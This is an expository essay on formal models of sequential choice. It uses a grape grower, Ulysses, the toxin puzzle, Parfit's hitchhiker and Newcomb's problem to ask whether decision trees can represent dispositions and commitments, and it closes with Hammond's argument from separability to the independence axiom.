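# Representing dispositions and commitments in formal models of sequential choice

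## What a decision tree records

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Sequential choice is the branch that deals with several choices over time, where the agent may learn something between choices and an early choice can open or close later ones. Its standard model is the decision tree, a diagram of the choices an agent will face, the chance events between them and the value of each possible result. Agents also have dispositions, form intentions and hold themselves to plans, and these have no obvious place in the diagram. Economists and philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1980s about whether the model is defective for leaving them out or whether they make no difference to what it is rational to do.

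### The parts of a tree

Suppose a grower's grapes are nearly ripe. She can sell the crop on the vine today for 60 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars) or wait a week, with a 0.4 chance of heavy rain. After the week, she looks at the grapes and decides whether to make wine or sell the fruit for juice. Dry grapes bring 100 as wine and 50 as juice. Soaked grapes bring 10 as wine and 40 as juice.

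At a choice node, the agent picks the next branch. The grower has three choice nodes: one today, one after a dry week and one after a wet week. At a chance node, something outside the agent's control, here the weather, determines the branch, and each branch has a stated probability. Every path through the tree leads to an end point with a payoff, a number for how much the agent values that result. In this example money can stand in for value, and the grower compares gambles by their expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

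*Consequentialism in dynamic games* points out that putting payoffs only at the ends of a decision tree assumes a strong form of consequentialism, the view that a person judges an act solely by its possible consequences. If the grower would be ashamed to go back on an earlier resolution, the modeller must either include that shame in the payoff at the end point or leave it out.

A subtree is the part of the tree from a given node onward. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, the economist Peter Hammond (2022) describes an agent who reaches a node as facing, in effect, a new decision tree that starts there. After a wet week, the grower's subtree has one choice node and two end points, worth 10 and 40, and no longer includes the 60 she turned down.

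An information state is everything the agent can tell about its situation when it chooses. So far, each of the grower's choice nodes has had its own. Suppose instead that she is abroad for the week and must send her instructions without knowing the weather. She can't tell the dry node from the wet node, so they share one information state and she must give the same order at both. A policy is a rule that assigns a choice to every information state the agent might be in, including those it will never reach if it follows the policy. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) uses the game-theoretic term "strategy" for this, and lets a strategy pick at random among the available acts. A plan is a policy that the agent has adopted.

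### Working backwards, and the table of policies

Backward induction solves a tree from its last choices to its first. After a dry week the grower would make wine, since 100 is more than 50, so the dry node is worth 100. After a wet week she would sell for juice, so the wet node is worth 40. With those two choices taken as settled, waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. That is more than 60, so she waits.

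The same problem can also be written as a table, in which she chooses once among whole policies. She has eight policies, since there are two options at each of three nodes, but the four that begin with a sale today all have the same payoff and can share a row.

| Policy | Dry week (0.6) | Wet week (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell today | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait; make wine either way | 100 | 10 | 64 |
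| Wait; wine if dry, juice if wet | 100 | 40 | 76 |
| Wait; juice if dry, wine if wet | 50 | 10 | 34 |
| Wait; sell for juice either way | 50 | 40 | 46 |

The general formula behind the last column, in the notation of Tewolde and colleagues, is

U(μ) = Σ P(z | μ) · u(z),

where μ is the policy, the sum runs over the end points z, u(z) is the payoff at z, and P(z | μ) is the probability of arriving there. That probability is a product with one factor for each step on the path. At a choice node the factor comes from the policy. At a chance node it comes from the tree. If the grower is abroad, only the rows that give one order for both kinds of weather remain open after waiting, and the best she can get is 64. Seeing the grapes before she decides is therefore worth 12 to her.

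The tree and the table both give 76 as the value of the best policy. They will always give the same value if the agent forgets nothing, keeps the same preferences throughout, ranks gambles by expected payoff, and faces chance probabilities that don't depend on its policy. Even then, the methods differ slightly. If the buyer had offered 80 today, selling would be best, and the table would assign 80 to every policy that begins with a sale, including one under which the grower would have turned soaked grapes into bad wine. Backward induction rules out that instruction, but the table provides no reason to reject it. What an agent would do at a node it never reaches matters as soon as someone else acts on a guess about it, though it seems not to matter here.

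### Ulysses and three ways of choosing

The standard example of changing preferences is Homer's Ulysses, who must sail past an island where the sirens' song lures sailors to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) represents his problem as a tree with two choice nodes. At the first, Ulysses either has his crew tie him to the mast or sails unrestrained. If they tie him, he makes no further choices and gets home to Ithaca with some humiliation. If he sails unrestrained, he hears the song and then chooses between staying on the island and sailing on. Before he leaves, he ranks hearing the sirens unrestrained and then going home first, going home humiliated second, and staying on the island last. He also knows that once he hears the song, he will want to stay.

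A naive chooser ignores that last piece of knowledge. He assumes that he can follow any path in the tree, and he draws up a table like this one:

| Policy | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Have the crew tie him to the mast | Home, some humiliation |
| Sail free, then stay with the sirens | Life on the island |
| Sail free, then go home | Home, no humiliation |

He picks the last row, sets off untied, and ends up with the outcome in the middle row.

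A sophisticated chooser predicts his later preferences and adapts to them, which amounts to backward induction with the later self's preferences at the later node. His table has only two acts in it:

| Act now | Will later choose the sirens (probability 1) | Will later choose Ithaca (probability 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Have the crew tie him to the mast | Home, some humiliation | Home, some humiliation |
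| Sail free | Life on the island | Home, no humiliation |

The table now lists his later choice among the states in its columns instead of among the options in its rows. He forecasts that choice as the grower forecasts rain, and he asks for the rope because of what he predicts.

A resolute chooser carries out an earlier plan despite his later preferences. He draws the same table as the naive chooser and picks the same row, but unlike the naive chooser, he sails on when he reaches the island. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen, the philosopher who introduced resolute choice, traces the older contrast between naive (or "myopic") and sophisticated choice to an article by the economist Robert Strotz.

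The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of whole plans, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally make each of its choices at the time. The grower's best plan is both. For Ulysses, sailing free and then going home is rationally choosable, but it is not rationally implementable if rational choice at the island follows the preferences he has there.

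A cruder kind of naivety leaves the second choice node out of the tree entirely. In Hammond's version of the story (*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, 2026), the naive sailors think they are only choosing between a short route and a long one. A sophisticated sailor who knows about the song but has no remedy for it takes the long route and gets home late. The sorceress Circe then tells Odysseus about wax for the ears and, after that, about the mast, and each piece of advice adds a move to the tree. The sophisticated chooser's result therefore depends heavily on which devices are available. He does well if there is a rope on board, but otherwise loses time that a resolute sailor would have saved.

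The case of Ulysses does not decide whether resolute choice is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory notes, resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that Ulysses does not meet, because his attitudes change. On the island he no longer wants what the plan was meant to achieve, and carrying it out would serve his earlier aims. A defender of resolute choice can grant that this change releases him from the plan, and can recommend tying him to the mast, without giving up anything that matters to the theory.

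The harder cases are those where the agent's aims stay the same. Defenders of resolute choice have mostly had in mind people whose stable preferences among gambles violate the independence axiom, the principle that a preference between two gambles does not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Such a person can judge a plan best at the outset but prefer to depart from it at a later node, even though their tastes have not changed. A defender then cannot excuse the departure by citing a change in tastes, and has to say whether the plan still binds. The encyclopedia entry itself favors the sophisticated chooser.

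### Dispositions, intentions, commitments and precommitments

A disposition is a standing fact about how an agent would choose in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. A grower who would sell grapes for juice if rain soaked them has that disposition in a dry year too.

An intention is a state of mind directed at a future act, and it can have effects that the act does not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness and no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and drinking the toxin earns nothing. Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars, but a person who expects to have no reason to drink when the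 afternoon comes will struggle to form the intention.

A commitment is a plan that the agent treats as settling a later choice, though it leaves the later options and payoffs unchanged. A precommitment is an earlier move that removes a later option or changes its payoff. Everyday speech uses "commitment" for both, which causes confusion. Ulysses precommits when he has himself tied to the mast. So does the worker in the encyclopedia's example who joins a retirement scheme that takes deposits from her pay, requires a month's notice to leave and penalises withdrawals. Promising a friend that she will save is also a precommitment if she hates breaking promises, because the promise makes spending the money worse for her. If she only resolves to save, and then treats the matter as closed when payday comes, she has made a commitment.

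A standard decision tree can represent a precommitment as a branch leading to a subtree with fewer options or different probabilities or payoffs. A disposition is harder to represent. It can be written as a policy or part of one, but the tree contains every policy, and none of its branches, probabilities or payoffs depends on which policy describes the agent. An intention is slightly easier to represent. In the toxin puzzle, a modeller can add a move called "form the intention" and attach a million dollars to it. But the agent can then make that move, collect the money and pour the toxin away. The tree does not link the sincerity of the intention to the later choice, and the puzzle depends on that link.

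A decision tree does not record commitments, by definition, and some theorists have built this omission into their account of behaviour. In the 2026 paper, Hammond specifies what an agent does at a node without reference to any earlier plan or intention about that node. Dynamic consistency, the agreement between what an agent plans and what it does, then holds "by construction". This is a legitimate way to set up a theory, but it is not evidence that plans are irrelevant, because the theory gets its consistency by leaving them out. The underlying principle, that choice at a node depends only on the subtree from that node, is called separability. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and McClennen have all rejected it in some form, holding that a plan can affect what is rational even where it changes no payoff.

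### What a chance probability cannot depend on

The form of the tree imposes a further limit. **A chance node's probabilities may depend on the path leading to it, but not on what the agent would choose at later nodes.** In Hammond's 2022 definition, each chance node carries its own probabilities for the nodes that follow it. Only one path leads to any node, so those probabilities can reflect everything that happened on the way. If the grower had first chosen between a plot on the hill and a plot in the valley, her tree would have two rain nodes, perhaps with a 0.2 probability of rain at one and 0.4 at the other. In the formula for expected payoff, however, the chance factors stay constant as the policy varies. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) describes this convention in game-theoretic terms, treating the policy of the "chance player" as a fixed part of the game.

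*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an article on agents who cannot rank all their options, calls the condition Plan-Independent Probabilities and mentions a problem devised by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus in which it fails. Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, ordinarily assumes something similar about the program's environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits Bell and colleagues with formalising in 2021 decision processes in which rewards or transitions may depend directly on the policy.

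Rain meets the condition, because whether it falls doesn't depend on what the grower would do with wet grapes. But suppose the water comes from a neighbour's sluice, and the neighbour makes juice, wants cheap fruit and knows her well. If she would sell him soaked grapes, he floods the field with probability 0.4. If she would make wine from them anyway, he has little to gain, and the probability is 0.1. The neighbour is then a predictor, someone whose earlier act depends on how the agent is disposed to choose later. The policy of waiting and making wine either way is now worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91, while the policy of making wine if the grapes are dry and juice if they are wet is still worth 76. Yet once the field is flooded, juice brings 40 and wine brings 10, as before.

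A table can record these facts by giving each row its own probability, but the tree has room for only one probability on the flood branch. A modeller who expects the grower to sell for juice will write 0.4 there, and the resulting tree will match the tree for rain branch by branch. Redrawing the neighbour as a second player would make the problem a game, but under backward induction the grower would still sell him the grapes after a flood, and he would still know that she would.

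The two growers have the same choices, probabilities and payoffs in that drawing, and their situations differ only in why the water comes. Must rational choice be the same in two problems with the same tree and payoffs?

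## Problems that share a tree and payoffs but seem to call for different choices

Philosophers have argued since 1969 about stranger examples than the grower and her neighbour. The odd feature of each is easiest to see by comparing the problem with a plainer one that has the same tree and payoffs.

### Two drivers in the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver there, a stranger, a large reward for a lift home, but he can't pay her until they arrive. In the example, he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, so she refuses, and he spends the night in the desert.

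Parfit argues that the man can't simply decide, at the roadside, to keep his promise. He knows he never acts against his own interest, so he already knows he will break it once he is home, and he can't decide to do something that he knows he won't do. He would have been better off as a trustworthy person, disposed to keep promises even when keeping them is worse for him.

Later versions raise the stakes and let the driver make mistakes. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a traveller who is dying in the desert and would owe the driver $1,000 from a cash machine in the city. Being left behind is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. In an earlier version by Yudkowsky, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading facial expressions, and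 both people are perfectly selfish, which removes gratitude as a motive.

The pseudonymous writer AlephNeil gives a version with smaller numbers, which is easier to follow, in the comments on *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, a post about the theory that an agent should choose the policy that is best by the probabilities it held before any observation. Reaching town is worth 10 to the traveller, and paying subtracts 1. The tree has two steps. The driver first stops or drives on, and if she drives on, the traveller gets 0. If she stops, he later either pays and gets 9 or refuses and gets 10.

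One driver reads the traveller's disposition and is right 90% of the time, about payers and refusers alike. Another ignores it and stops 90% of the time for anyone.

| Traveller's policy | Driver who reads dispositions | Driver who stops for anybody |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Refuse in town | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 |

A modeller who draws the tree for a traveller who pays will write 0.9 on the "stops" branch whether or not the driver reads dispositions, so the two trees will be identical. But the better choice depends on the driver. If the driver reads dispositions, paying has an expected payoff of 8.1 and refusing has 1.0. If the driver doesn't, paying still has 8.1 but refusing has 9.0. The drivers differ only in what they would do if the traveller were a refuser. As with the neighbour's flood, the tree has room for only one of two probabilities,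 in this case the probability that the driver stops for a payer.

The driver need not be especially perceptive. If she is right with probability *p*, a payer expects 9*p* and a refuser expects 10(1 − *p*). Being a payer is better when

9*p* > 10(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 10/19 ≈ 0.526.

Yudkowsky and Soares use stakes that make the payment tiny compared with the value of the rescue, so the threshold falls to 1,000/1,999, or about 50.03%. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* accordingly notes that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

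Accuracy is a slightly misleading measure here, since what matters is how much more likely the driver is to stop for a payer than for a refuser. If she stops for payers with probability *a* and for refusers with probability *b*, payers do better when 9*a* > 10*b*. A driver who stops for 2% of payers and 1% of refusers is barely more accurate than a coin flip, but payers still have an expected payoff of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for refusers.

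It also matters what the driver uses to predict whether the traveller will pay. *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, a post on the details that problems with predictors tend to leave out, observes that a poker face can fool someone who relies on facial expressions. A refuser who hides his intentions perfectly gets a lift as often as a payer does, so his expected payoff is 9.0, the same as with the driver who stops for anybody. The problem therefore depends a good deal on Parfit's stipulation that the traveller can't deceive others.

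If the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller who never pays can't be in town, so asking whether he is rational to refuse there starts from a contradiction. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* avoids this with a fallible driver, who draws a number from 1 to 10,000, picks up anyone if the number is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly whether the traveller will pay. Travellers who never pay then reach town, though rarely, so one can ask what they should do there.

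In town, the payoffs in the remaining subtree are 9 for paying and 10 for refusing, whoever the driver was. Under both main theories of rational choice, the traveller should refuse. Causal decision theorists rank acts by what they would cause, and paying now can't cause a rescue that has already happened. Evidential decision theorists rank acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them, and for a traveller who is already safe, the news that he is $1,000 poorer is bad.

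Yudkowsky and Soares think he should pay. In their functional decision theory, the agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, including results that come about because someone predicted that output. Parfit concludes that, on the self-interest theory he is examining, it is rational to make oneself trustworthy if one can, but still irrational to pay.

AlephNeil attributes the difficulty to a missing kind of node. Besides choice nodes and chance nodes, the hitchhiker's problem needs nodes where the branch taken depends on the player's strategy for some information state, whether or not the player has carried it out yet.

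### The toxin, with and without the offer

The toxin puzzle also involves a detector, but it detects an intention. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) has a brain scanner check at midnight whether the person intends to drink the toxin, and leaves her free to change her mind once the million is in her bank account.

In the plainer problem, she bought a lottery ticket and had the same chance of waking up to a million. In the afternoon, someone puts a vial of the same toxin in front of her. Both problems have the same tree, in which the money arrives or doesn't and she then chooses whether to drink. Drinking changes the outcome only by adding a day's illness. Nobody would drink after a lottery win, but whether she should drink after passing the scan is disputed, even though her remaining payoffs are the same.

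Kavka considers several ways to get the money without the illness. She might form the intention now and plan to drop it after midnight, but then she doesn't intend to drink; at most she intends to intend. Her son suggests setting a penalty for not drinking, such as losing all her assets to her least favourite political party or being killed by a hitman she has hired. These precommitments would solve the problem by changing the payoffs, so the billionaire's contract forbids them, along with hypnosis and arranging to forget the relevant facts.

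<br>

Kavka also stipulates that either she is the first to receive the offer or past winners drank the toxin less often than past losers. She therefore cannot hope, as a last resort, that winning the money goes with drinking in practice. This stipulation distinguishes the scanner from the driver in the desert. If she sincerely intends at midnight to drink and changes her mind at noon, the scanner's reading was still correct, and she keeps both the money and her health. By contrast, a driver who picked up a traveller expecting to be paid later would have misjudged him if he then decided not to pay.

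Kavka argues that she can't simply form the intention to drink because an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. The million-dollar prize gives her a strong reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink, and she can't intend at will any more than she can believe at will.

The difficulty remains even if the scanner is less accurate. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) replaces the scanner with a lie detector that can err in either direction, and estimates that present methods are 70% to 80% accurate. At 75% accuracy, sincerely intending to drink the toxin would raise the player's chance of the million from 25% to 75%. For most people, that increase is still worth far more than avoiding a day of illness. The model yields a best course of action, but Wapner judges that course irrational and concludes that the model is useless to a rational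 player.

Kavka holds that the woman has no reason to drink when the time comes. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold instead that a person who did well to plan to drink is rationally required to follow through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice reports that this conclusion has not won widespread agreement. Some philosophers find it so implausible that they count it against the theory behind it. Even Gauthier and McClennen's argument gives no reason to drink after a lottery win, because in that case the woman gained nothing by planning to drink.

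### A predictor and a lesion

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this family, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and left it empty otherwise.

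The smoking lesion problem comes from Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer, but an arterial lesion causes a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

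One table of payoffs serves for both problems:

| | The million is there (box B full; no cancer) | The million is missing (box B empty; cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand (take only box B; don't smoke) | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take the thousand (take both boxes; smoke) | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The same tree can also represent both problems. The first node determines whether the million is there. The agent then chooses at one of two nodes, which share an information state because she can't see inside box B or foresee her own future. The correlation can be equally strong in both problems too. If everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did, 99% of smokers would get the cancer and 99% of non-smokers would avoid it, matching the predictor's success rate.

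In both problems the agent's act doesn't affect whether the million is there, and taking the thousand leaves her $1,000 richer either way. Causal decision theorists therefore take both boxes and smoke. Evidential decision theorists, on the standard account, take one box and don't smoke, since in each case taking the thousand is evidence that the million isn't there. Yudkowsky and Soares take one box and smoke. They also report an argument by Allan Gibbard and William Harper that no rational agent can consistently do this.

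The dispute is over where the correlation comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats medical cases, in which one condition causes both a symptom and a tempting behaviour, as realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. There is a good case for this, since MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that if every arrow in a diagram of Newcomb's problem must represent causation, the diagram needs a variable for the agent's predisposition, with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. Replacing "predisposition" with "lesion" and "prediction" with "cancer" gives a diagram of the smoking lesion.

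Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe computing the same sum. If both work properly, it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. The cancer involves no such calculation, so the agent can imagine smoking while her chance of cancer stays the same. The comparison depends on reasoning about a procedure giving an output that it logically could not give, and they concede that they lack a satisfactory account of how to do this.

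Their other argument requires the reader to accept less. In it, a causal decision theorist is offered two binding precommitments, one made before the predictor's prediction, to take one box, and one made before the cancer spreads, not to smoke. She will accept the first because it makes a full box much likelier, and reject the second because it does nothing for her health. So by her own standards she must recognise that the two problems differ. But the difference she recognises lies in what she can still influence before the prediction. It doesn't follow that she should leave the thousand afterwards, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess, accept this change of advice over time as rational.

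AlephNeil handles the lesion differently, by treating the agent as a program. In Newcomb's problem the predictor only reads the program, whereas the lesion must have written part of it before the agent could choose anything. On this account, an updateless agent deletes what the lesion wrote and chooses its whole program afresh. This replaces the correlation with an ordinary chance node, so the agent smokes. One reader commented that reframing the problem to get the correct answer "seems like cheating". The objection has some force, since the correlation was part of the problem as stated.

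Other philosophers reach the same verdicts by different routes. Ellery Eells argued that an evidential decision theorist should also take both boxes, because a rational agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of her choice and the prediction. If she knows what they are, she learns nothing more from her choice about what is in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a defence of this type also allows her to smoke. Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich favour taking one box, mainly because people who do so end up richer. David Lewis, who favours taking both, replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational, so two-boxers like him never had the chance to take a million. He concedes that this reply needn't move a one-boxer, and calls the dispute a standoff.

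It remains one. According to Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

The tree is not quite neutral between causal and evidential decision theory. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz explains that the states in a decision table should be independent of the acts, and that the two theories differ over the kind of independence required. Causal decision theorists require only causal independence, and can assign one fixed probability to "box B full". Evidential decision theorists require probabilistic independence, which fails in both problems.

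### Two boxes in plain sight

Now suppose that box B is transparent too. The predictor has put the million in it if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher.

The same tree arises without a predictor if an eccentric tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to fill box B and the agent finds the boxes afterwards. In both cases, the first node determines whether the box is full or empty, and the agent then chooses. Because the agent can see the money, each choice node has its own information state. If a coin decided the contents, nobody would leave the $1,000 behind. Causal decision theorists would also take both boxes in the predictor case, and so, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, would most people. Functional decision theorists would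 leave the $1,000, even when they can see the million in box B.

Evidential decision theorists take only box B when it is opaque, but take both boxes when it is transparent. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, the choice is evidence about what box B contains only while its contents are unknown. This leads to an awkward attitude to information. Seeing the grapes before deciding was worth 12 to the grower, but an evidential decision theorist facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because blindfolded she would take only box B, and the predictor would have foreseen this and filled it.

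Yudkowsky and Soares say that taking one box here is precisely equivalent to paying the driver in the desert, and the payoffs do match if the dying traveller starts with $1,000 in the bank. If he reaches town, he has the equivalent of $1,000,000 if he pays and $1,001,000 if he refuses. If the driver leaves him behind, he has $1,000. An agent facing the transparent boxes has the same three possible payoffs, provided it always takes the $1,000 when box B is empty.

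Still, many people want to pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this difference comes from how the stories are told. In the driver story, the vivid image is death in the desert, and refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. In the other, the vivid image is a visible pile of money. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. At least part of the difference has a less dismissive explanation, which is that people who would feel bad about cheating their rescuer do not really face payoffs of 9 and 10. That explanation doesn't apply to the version with two perfectly selfish people.

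### What each tree leaves out

The omissions are of three kinds.

| Missing from the tree | Problem | Plainer problem with the same tree |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's response to the agent's disposition | Parfit's hitchhiker | A driver who stops for anybody |
| | Transparent Newcomb | The same boxes, filled by a coin toss |
| A reward for an intention | The toxin puzzle | The toxin after a lottery win |
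| The source of a correlation | Newcomb's problem | The smoking lesion |

In Newcomb's problem, too, the predictor responds to the agent's disposition. Comparing this problem with the lesion case raises the question of when a correlation between an act and an earlier state should count as a response.

No single repair works for all of these problems. The obvious one is to give each policy its own probability, which worked for the grower's flood and also works for the hitchhiker, where a payer gets a probability of 0.9 and a refuser 0.1. In the smoking lesion, a modeller who takes the probabilities from the statistics will put a 99% chance of cancer beside "smoke" and 1% beside "don't smoke", so not smoking will have the higher expected payoff. Causal and functional decision theorists both regard that recommendation as a mistake. With the toxin, it is unclear what probabilities to write, since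 drinking or declining in the afternoon does not settle what the person intended at midnight.

Some puzzles about plans don't need a predictor or a scanner. The sequential Allais problem arises from preferences that violate the independence axiom, and Abraham's choice between obeying God and sparing Isaac is a puzzle because he can't rank the two options.

How many of the pairs in the table call for different choices depends on the decision theory. A causal decision theorist treats both members of every pair alike. She refuses to pay either driver, declines the toxin, and takes the extra thousand every time. A standard evidential decision theorist also treats them alike, though she gives up the thousand in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. The choices differ only for someone who would pay the driver who reads dispositions, drink the toxin after passing the scan, or leave the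 thousand in the predictor case but not in the lesion or coin-toss case. Still, the evidential decision theorist needs more information than the tree gives, because she would take both boxes if a coin toss had determined what was in the opaque box, and the tree for that case is the same as the tree for the predictor.

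## The view that the tree is enough

The simplest response to these pairs of problems is that the tree leaves nothing out. If two subtrees match, a rational agent may do the same things in both, and the traveller who has reached town should ignore how he got there. This is the principle of separability. Its most developed defence comes from Hammond, who argued in a 1988 paper that anyone who accepts separability and two other conditions must also accept the independence axiom.

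### The case for looking only ahead

A choice can change only what comes after it. After a wet week, the grower can't get back the 60 she turned down or make the week dry. Anyone who thinks the lost 60 should affect her choice has to explain how it makes the soaked grapes better for wine. If she forgot the week but could still see the subtree, she would know enough to choose between 10 and 40.

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, objects to the usual practice of reducing a multi-stage problem to one choice among plans, because people seldom commit irrevocably to their decisions. If a theory recommends plans that the agent will later want to drop, the agent may revise them "even though nothing unforeseen has happened". Hammond finds this fault in the main rivals to expected utility theory, the theory that agents should maximise expected payoff.

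The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own preferences in an example by the economist Maurice Allais violated the independence axiom. In a passage that Hammond quotes, he compares his situation to that of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference looks trifling. The man then reflects that if he already had the car, he certainly wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio for it. The radio costs the same either way, so Savage concludes that the man has made an error, and he thinks preferences among gambles can contain similar errors.

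### Hammond's theorem

Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, quotes the opening of the 1988 paper, where Hammond describes as "almost unquestioned" the hypothesis that acts are valued by their consequences. To apply the hypothesis to trees, Hammond uses a behaviour rule, β, that gives the set β(T, n) of acceptable moves at each choice node n of each tree T. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, summarises the three conditions that he places on this rule:

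1. The rule covers every finite tree whose chance probabilities are all positive, and it always finds at least one move acceptable: β(T, n) ≠ ∅.
2. The acceptable moves at a node are the same in the subtree as in the full tree: β(T, n) = β(T≥n, n), where T≥n is the subtree that starts at n. This is separability, though Hammond's name for it is consistency.
3. Trees with the same available consequences lead to the same chosen consequences. Let F(T) be the set of gambles that the agent could obtain in T by following some policy, and Φ(T) the set that it might obtain by following the rule. If F(T) = F(T′), then Φ(T) = Φ(T′).

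Hammond calls the third condition consequentialism. In a remark quoted in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he infers from it that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour.

Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* reviews what the three conditions imply. For trees that contain only choices, they imply that the agent acts on a complete and transitive ranking of consequences. A complete ranking compares any two consequences, and a transitive one ranks x at least as high as z whenever it ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z. When the trees also contain chance nodes, the ranking covers gambles and must satisfy the independence axiom. Conversely, an agent with such a ranking can meet all three conditions. If behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximises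 expected payoff.

Continuity is a separate assumption. Suppose a person prefers the gamble with the smaller chance of death, however small the difference, and considers the chance of a prize only to break ties. This person satisfies all three conditions, but no single scale of payoffs can represent their preferences. Hammond's 2022 paper contains an abstract example of such preferences.

### The sequential Allais problem

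A variant of Allais's example shows how the theorem works. A person draws one of 100 tickets. If the ticket is one of the 34 that are marked, the person chooses between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33/34 chance of 2,500 and a 1/34 chance of nothing. The other 66 tickets pay 2,400 in one version of the problem and nothing in the other.

Suppose first that the person has to choose before the draw. The two options then amount to these:

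| | Take the 2,400 | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Other tickets pay 2,400 | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing |
| Other tickets pay nothing | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 |

Many people prefer the 2,400 in the first row and the gamble in the second. In the first row, taking the gamble means giving up a certain gain and accepting a small chance of winning nothing. In the second row, they will probably win nothing anyway, so a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower seems acceptable for a larger prize.

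No scale of payoffs fits both preferences. Let u(x) be the payoff of receiving x, with u(0) = 0. The preference in the first row requires

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400),

which simplifies to 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500). The preference in the second row requires 0.34 u(2,400) < 0.33 u(2,500).

A defender of the usual preferences can reply that this is only a reason to reject expected utility theory. Hammond's argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't assume that theory. Suppose the person now chooses after the draw, and write λ for the certain 2,400, μ for the gamble, and ν for whatever the other tickets pay. Someone who has drawn a marked ticket faces a subtree with two options, λ and μ. This subtree is the same in both versions, so by separability the acceptable choice is too. Suppose it is λ. Seen from the start, the person then has the compound gamble 0.34λ + 0.66ν,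 though 0.34μ + 0.66ν was also available. A person who chooses before the draw chooses between the same two compound gambles, in a tree of a different shape. By the third condition, that person must also end up with 0.34λ + 0.66ν.

Nothing here depends on the number 34 or on what the other tickets pay. For any gambles λ, μ and ν, and any probability α between 0 and 1,

αλ + (1 − α)ν ≽ αμ + (1 − α)ν if and only if λ ≽ μ,

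where "≽" means "is at least as good as". This is the independence axiom. People who accept the three conditions must therefore choose the same column in both rows of the table.

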